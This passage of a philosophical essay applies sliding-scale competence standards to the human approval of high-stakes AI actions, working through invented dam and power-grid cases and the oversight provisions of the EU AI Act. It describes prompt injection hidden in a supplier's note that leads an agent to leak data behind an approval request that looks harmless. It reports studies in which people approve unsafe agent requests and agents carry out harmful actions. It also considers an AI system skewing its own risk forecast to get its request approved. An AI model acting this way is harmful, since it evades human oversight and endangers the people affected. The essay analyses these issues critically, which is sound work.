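Finding a patient incompetent is useful only if someone better can decide instead. Joe's sister may not be better. Suppose she scores 65. If Joe needs 75 to refuse the operation because his life is at stake, she needs 75 to refuse it for him, because his life is equally at stake when she decides. She falls short too. A supporter of Buchanan and Brock's scale can correctly reply that she needs only 30 to agree to the operation, but then she has authority only if she picks the option that others consider safe.

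If the required level of competence rises with the stakes and has no cap, it can exceed what any human can reach. For example, Nadia can open a dam's spillway, which will flood a valley where 2,000 people live, or keep it shut and hope that the dam holds. If each option has its own threshold, the uncapped formula requires a competence score of 63 to open the spillway and 97 to keep it shut. Many people score high enough to open it, but no one scores high enough to keep it shut, however good their reasons. The standard has then become an outcome test, because it rules out one of the two choices regardless of who makes it.

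If the whole choice has a single threshold, as den Hartogh argues, Nadia needs 97 for either answer, and nobody is competent to give one. A surrogate doesn't help, because the surrogate is human too. The water is rising, and if the spillway stays shut because nobody is competent to open it, the city is in the same danger as if Nadia had decided to gamble.

### What to do when nobody passes

The simplest remedy is to cap the threshold, since one that nobody meets doesn't distinguish competent people from incompetent ones. The zone of uncertainty that Kim and Berens describe suggests where to put the cap, though it isn't meant for that purpose. If the threshold always stays within the zone, people above the zone, who are "obviously" competent, may make any decision, whatever the stakes.

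Suppose the zone ends at 80 and Nadia scores 88. She passes, and the city has someone in charge. But she would pass just as easily with five lives at stake. Calling her "competent" in both cases may make people feel safer than they are, because the cap determines who decides without making the decision any less likely to go wrong.

Another remedy is to drop the absolute standard and give the decision to the best decision-maker available. This requires only a ranking, so it nearly always produces an answer. Den Hartogh discusses a rule of this kind, under which a patient has authority once we have more reason to trust her judgment of her interests than our own. He thinks this isn't enough, because others could then take over whenever they were sure she was about to harm herself. Joe's surgeon can probably reason better about tumours than Joe can, and the same is probably true of most surgeons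 and their patients. A comparison would have to favour patients heavily to reflect their claim to run their own lives.

Nadia has no such claim over the city, so the comparison suits her case better. If her deputy scores 92 and is standing next to her, the deputy should probably decide, but Nadia should decide if the deputy is two hours away.

A default avoids asking anyone to decide on the day. Den Hartogh's helmet law, for example, overrides every rider, including the most capable, without implying that any of them is incompetent. Lord Donaldson's rule that doubts should favour preserving life is another default. Defaults work best when one option is much safer than the rest or much easier to undo. They work badly when doing nothing is one of the dangerous options, unless someone has planned for that, as they would have if Nadia had been instructed to open the spillway once the water reached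 a certain mark.

But somebody has to write those instructions, and instructions for every dam in the country put even more lives at stake than Nadia's decision does. On an uncapped scale, the writers would be less competent to write them than she is to ignore them. There are good reasons to trust the writers, since they had months to think, could test the rule, and weren't frightened. But they still fall short on an uncapped scale, because even at their best they don't score above 95. So a default can be a remedy only if we give up the uncapped scale, at least for the people who write the rules.

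### Evidence that no assessor can get

A risk-evidence scale seems to avoid the problem, because the ability it requires stays within ordinary people's reach. The confidence it requires is H/(H + W), where H is the harm of honouring an incompetent choice and W is the wrong of overriding a competent person. This is below 100% as long as overriding a competent person is wrong. If H is a thousand times as bad as W, the assessor has to be about 99.9% sure.

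He may never be that sure of anybody. Suppose he thinks there is a 2% chance that his test relies on a mistaken theory of competence, and that if it does, the people who pass it aren't competent. Repeating the test can't make him more than 98% sure that someone is competent. Once H is more than 49 times W, everyone fails, although everyone may in fact be competent. This is less final than failing an uncapped scale of ability, since a better theory or test could change the result. But when the decision has to be made, nobody is left to make it, just as with the uncapped scale.

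Bromwich and Rid argue for checking understanding more carefully in riskier studies because people who understand a high risk are less willing to take it, so someone who volunteers is more likely to have misunderstood. This leads to a related difficulty. In an invented example, 10% of the people invited to a very dangerous trial misunderstand it. Of these, 80% volunteer, compared with 1% of those who understand, so about 90% of the volunteers have misunderstood. If a quiz gives the right result nine times in ten, a volunteer who passes is still only about 50% likely to understand the trial. Passing a second quiz would raise this to about 90%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, and they won't be if the volunteer has just learnt the answers.

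All this assumes that the extra evidence has to show competence. If higher stakes instead require stronger proof of *in*competence, assessors will eventually be unable to disqualify anyone, and everyone will keep the right to decide. At extreme stakes, the result depends almost entirely on whether competence or incompetence has to be proved.

A risk-evidence scale handles the missing surrogate better, provided the assessor measures H, the harm of honouring an incompetent choice, against what would happen if someone else decided. If Nadia's replacement is just as likely to make a disastrous mistake, overriding her prevents no harm, so H and the required confidence are both zero. If a much better engineer is available by telephone, H is very large. An assessor who wants to take the decision away from Nadia therefore has to identify someone who would decide better.

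## Is any human competent to approve a high-stakes AI action?

Nadia knows what opening her spillway will do, but an official who has to approve an AI system's plan may be unable to work out the plan herself or check all of it. A limited search found no author who applies a sliding scale of competence to such approvals, so the application here is an inference from the medical debate.

Some work comes near the subject. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) uses Grisso and Appelbaum's four abilities to study how machine learning affects people's autonomy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for human oversight, and asks who is qualified to oversee an AI system and what happens when nobody can do it effectively. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) contains a sliding scale of human involvement. AI may enter data on its own, propose content moderation decisions for humans to supervise, and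 only assist the humans who control surgical robots or autonomous weapons. Unlike a risk-ability scale, this scale determines whether a human decides rather than how able the human must be. Someone who adopted both scales would reserve for humans the decisions that the fewest humans are competent to make.

### A request from the grid

Petra works for a company that runs a national power grid. An AI system that helps to manage the grid asks her to approve new software for the protective relays, which cut off a faulty line before the fault can spread. With the new software, the lines could carry more power. Installing it erases the old version for good. There is a 2% chance that the new software has a flaw that will cause a long blackout and kill 1,000 people, so approving it costs 20 lives on average. If Petra refuses, the grid carries on safely as before. (All the numbers about Petra are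 invented.)

Approving is riskier than refusing, so suppose a risk-ability scale sets the threshold at 75 for approving and 30 for refusing. If Petra scores 60, she is competent to refuse but not to approve, which is the reverse of Joe's position when his doctors offer him a safe operation. If the same software ran a whole continent's grids, an uncapped threshold for approving might pass 95, and no human would be competent to approve.

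Few people would object to this result. When Petra can't approve, everyone keeps their electricity, and the system can request approval again once engineers have tested the software. She may not need to know much about relays to refuse, and knowing that the change is permanent and untested could be enough. Similarly, Mrs. P could perhaps refuse a feeding tube without comparing the alternatives.

Now suppose that a hot summer is coming, and the old relays have a 3% chance of failing under the load, which would again kill 1,000 people. The new software would remove this danger if it works. Refusing would now lead to 30 deaths on average, while approving would still lead to 20. With separate thresholds, the bar for approving might fall to 40 and the bar for refusing might rise to 65. Petra, with her score of 60, would then be competent to approve but not to refuse, like Joe.

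The 3% forecast may well have come from the AI system itself. If the system overestimates the danger of waiting, it lowers the standard of competence for approving its own request and raises the standard for refusing it. Joe's surgeon, who estimates the risks of refusing surgery, has a similar influence over him. But Joe can ask another surgeon, whereas Petra may have no other source for the forecast.

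Den Hartogh's single threshold for the whole choice would prevent this reversal, because Petra would need the same score for either answer. Whether she is competent then depends on how one measures the stakes. The two options differ by only 10 lives, which might put the threshold at 50. But the worst outcome of either answer is 1,000 deaths, which might put it at 75.

| Situation | Threshold to approve | Threshold to refuse | What Petra is competent to do |
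|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is safe, separate thresholds | 75 | 30 | Refuse |
| Waiting is riskier, separate thresholds | 40 | 65 | Approve |
| Waiting is riskier, one threshold based on the gap | 50 | 50 | Either |
| Waiting is riskier, one threshold based on the worst outcome | 75 | 75 | Neither |

The gap seems to be the wrong measure here, because a good engineer could lose fewer lives on average than either option would by finding out whether the software is flawed. If she could check it perfectly, she would refuse in the 2% of cases where it has a flaw, accepting the danger from the old relays, and approve in all the others. The average loss would then be 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 lives, 19.4 fewer than if she approved without checking. Her skill would save nearly twice as many lives as the gap between the options. If the average loss were 20 lives for both options, the gap would be zero and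 almost anyone could decide under a scale based on it, though skill would matter about as much as before.

But finding Petra incompetent to give either answer doesn't produce a better decision. If nobody is competent to answer, nothing happens, as at Nadia's dam, and here that means 30 lives lost on average.

If there is time, the company should probably check the software first. Suppose engineers need a week to test it, and the old relays have a 0.2% chance of failing in that week. Waiting would lead to 2 deaths on average, but if the test catches every flaw, the average total falls from 20 deaths to under 3. Testing first is the right choice on a risk-investment scale, and it doesn't require Petra to be more capable than she is.

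### Permission that isn't hers to give

If Petra's manager takes the decision away from her, he does it to protect the people who depend on the grid, not for her own good. So the charge of paternalism, whether soft or hard, doesn't apply here, though it motivates much of the opposition to sliding scales in medicine.

This also changes the balance of errors. W, the wrong of overriding a competent person, is large for Joe because his surgeon would be operating against his will. If Petra's replacement would decide at least as well, overriding her may only offend her and delay some work, so the company can reasonably ask to be much surer of her competence. Pugh objected to harder tests for patients because W tends to grow with the stakes, but the insult to Petra hardly grows. Requirements that rise with risk are therefore easier to defend for officials than for patients.

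When Joe competently agrees to surgery, he also gives up his claim that the surgeon leave his body alone. Petra, however skilled an engineer she is, can't give up any claim by approving an action on behalf of a man whose breathing machine stops in a blackout. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, describes the same problem with self-driving cars. The buyer signs consent forms, but nobody asks the bystanders whom the car might hit.

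Requiring consent from everyone at risk would let one objector block any dam or power line, so it can't be the general rule. Petra's authority has to come from other sources, such as a law that permits the company to run the grid, a regulator that supervises the company, and a job that includes decisions like this one. Her competence makes her fit to use that authority but doesn't give it to her.

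Institutions may also help when nobody can know what they are agreeing to. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that informed consent is impossible for AI systems that can change how they work after people have agreed to use them. It holds that consent can still be valid if institutions protect people's autonomy. A right to withdraw later could protect someone who signs up for an app, but it can't protect the people on Petra's grid, because the change is permanent.

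Campaigners have demanded a kind of public permission for a much larger decision: whether to develop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute also complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

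Buy-in is weaker than consent, because a technology can have strong public support and still endanger people who oppose it. The Statement doesn't say how much support would be enough, or that the public must understand what it supports. Scientists would judge whether the technology is safe, and the public would decide only whether it wants it. This seems sensible if few voters could judge the safety of superintelligence, but the scientists might not meet an uncapped standard of competence either.

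Both conditions apply only to lifting the ban, so the Statement sets a higher standard for saying yes than for saying no, as in Petra's case when waiting was safe. People who think delay would be very harmful, perhaps because they expect superintelligence to cure diseases, will object that waiting has risks too.

### How well do people judge what agents ask?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for its user, such as sending messages or changing files. Many agents ask for approval before an important step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well 80 unpaid volunteers judged such requests. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six of them for actions that would have broken a restriction the user had set.

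In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the final request suggests a problem.

Hossain and colleagues assigned 20 volunteers to each of four approval screens:

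| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

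Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the results were also consistent with no effect. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and they tested volunteers recruited through social media rather than specialists judging requests in their own field.

The results are a reason to check what Petra's screen shows her before judging her competence. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a patient counts as understanding if he can follow an explanation suited to him, and an official presumably deserves the same help. But when a violation depended on several connected steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the spelled-out consequence. The explanation also depends on software that tracks what the agent has done, and in a separate test that software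 missed about 11% of violations.

With the best screen, 29 of the 132 requests that people approved were unsafe, or 22%. That figure is high partly because half of all the requests were unsafe. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and people approved at the same rates, about 0.3% of the approved requests would be unsafe, though people who rarely see an unsafe request may pay less attention and approve more of them. A rate of 0.3% might be acceptable for emails, but it could be far too high for permanent changes to a power grid.

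These mistakes don't show that the volunteers were incompetent, because having an ability is different from using it. Someone who approves a bad request in 16 seconds might have spotted the problem in a minute. The 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) about their everyday use of AI could describe lapses in their oversight, but often hadn't noticed them at the time. So Petra's assurance that she is paying attention isn't strong evidence that she is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. Petra might score 60 in the morning and much less at the end of a night shift.

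*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied web pages designed to manipulate people, found somewhat better results for supervision. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent, although some missed what it did because the screen changed too fast. They did well largely by being cautious, often stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. That works when stopping is harmless, but during Petra's hot summer, someone who stops every surprising request may cause the blackout she is trying to avoid.

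### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (Article 26(2); European Commission, *Article 26*). "Competence" here seems to mean professional skill. The Act also requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of these systems (Article 14(3); European Commission, *Article 14*).

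Article 14(3) most resembles a risk-investment scale, because it requires more or better precautions as the risk rises but does not say that the overseer must be more capable. Article 26(2) could support a risk-ability scale if "necessary" means necessary for the level of risk, but "necessary" could also mean whatever skill the task requires, whatever the stakes.

On either reading, the law assumes that a suitable person exists. If nobody has the necessary competence to oversee a system, its owner can't comply with Article 26(2). The natural conclusion is that the owner shouldn't use the system at all, not that the system may act without anyone's approval.

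The powers in Article 14(4) are mostly powers to say no. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse what a system produces, and to stop it "in a safe state". The powers to reverse and stop don't help Petra much, because she can't reverse the installation and, if the old relays are failing, stopping the system may not leave the grid in a safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects more broadly that these requirements presuppose a kind of control that is hard to establish for AI agents in practice.

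For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for grid changes would catch some mistakes, but fewer if both people relied on the AI system's forecast.

These duties don't yet bind Petra's employer. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into certain regulated products. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 26(2).

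Even then, the duties won't cover every AI system on a power grid. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to draft guidelines, counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes a system that only warns the control room of a likely outage, because the warning is one precaution among several. Petra's system would probably count as high-risk if it is meant to help protect the grid.

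### When the system is the best candidate

Suppose the continental version of Petra's decision requires a score of 97. No human scores above 95, but the AI system that wrote the relay software might score 98 on the same scale. That system would then be the only candidate competent to approve its own request. Giving the decision to the most competent candidate available would have the same result, even without a threshold.

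This seems to be a good reason not to use a patient's test for this job. An assessor checks how well Joe understands and reasons but doesn't ask whether his goals are good, because it is his life. The AI system could pass the same test perfectly and still be pursuing something the people on the grid would hate. A brilliant engineer who had taken a bribe from the relay manufacturer could pass it too. When a decision mostly affects other people, they need grounds to trust the decision-maker's aims as well as abilities.

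Having the relevant information doesn't guarantee that a system will act well on it, either. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-using agents on tasks that would harm someone. When a DeepSeek model was always shown the page containing the crucial fact before it had to decide, it still carried out the harmful action in 39 to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an email that the model didn't have to open, it usually left the email unopened. One version, which reasoned before acting, opened the email in 48% of runs. It did the harm in 14% of those runs, compared with 88% of the runs in which it didn't open the email. A more capable system might do better, but someone would have to test that.

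Software can also be good at noticing bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions by an assistant and referred 10 of them to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. The sample is small, but a reviewer like that could help Petra while leaving the final decision on referred actions to her.

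Letting the relay system approve its own request would mean having no approval step. That can be reasonable for some actions. Protective relays already cut off faulty lines without human approval, because a person would be far too slow. But people tested those relays and decided in advance to let them do this, and the new software has had no such test.

If neither Petra nor the system is a suitable judge of the whole request, the company can ask her to approve something smaller. It could install the software at one substation and keep the old version everywhere else, with spare relays ready. A flaw might then black out a town for an hour, and a score of 60 could be enough to approve a trial with that risk. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared whether they could undo an agent's action. A trial at one substation won't help if a record heatwave arrives tonight and the old relays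 are about to fail everywhere. The company would need to have decided beforehand who answers the request in that case, or what happens if nobody does.
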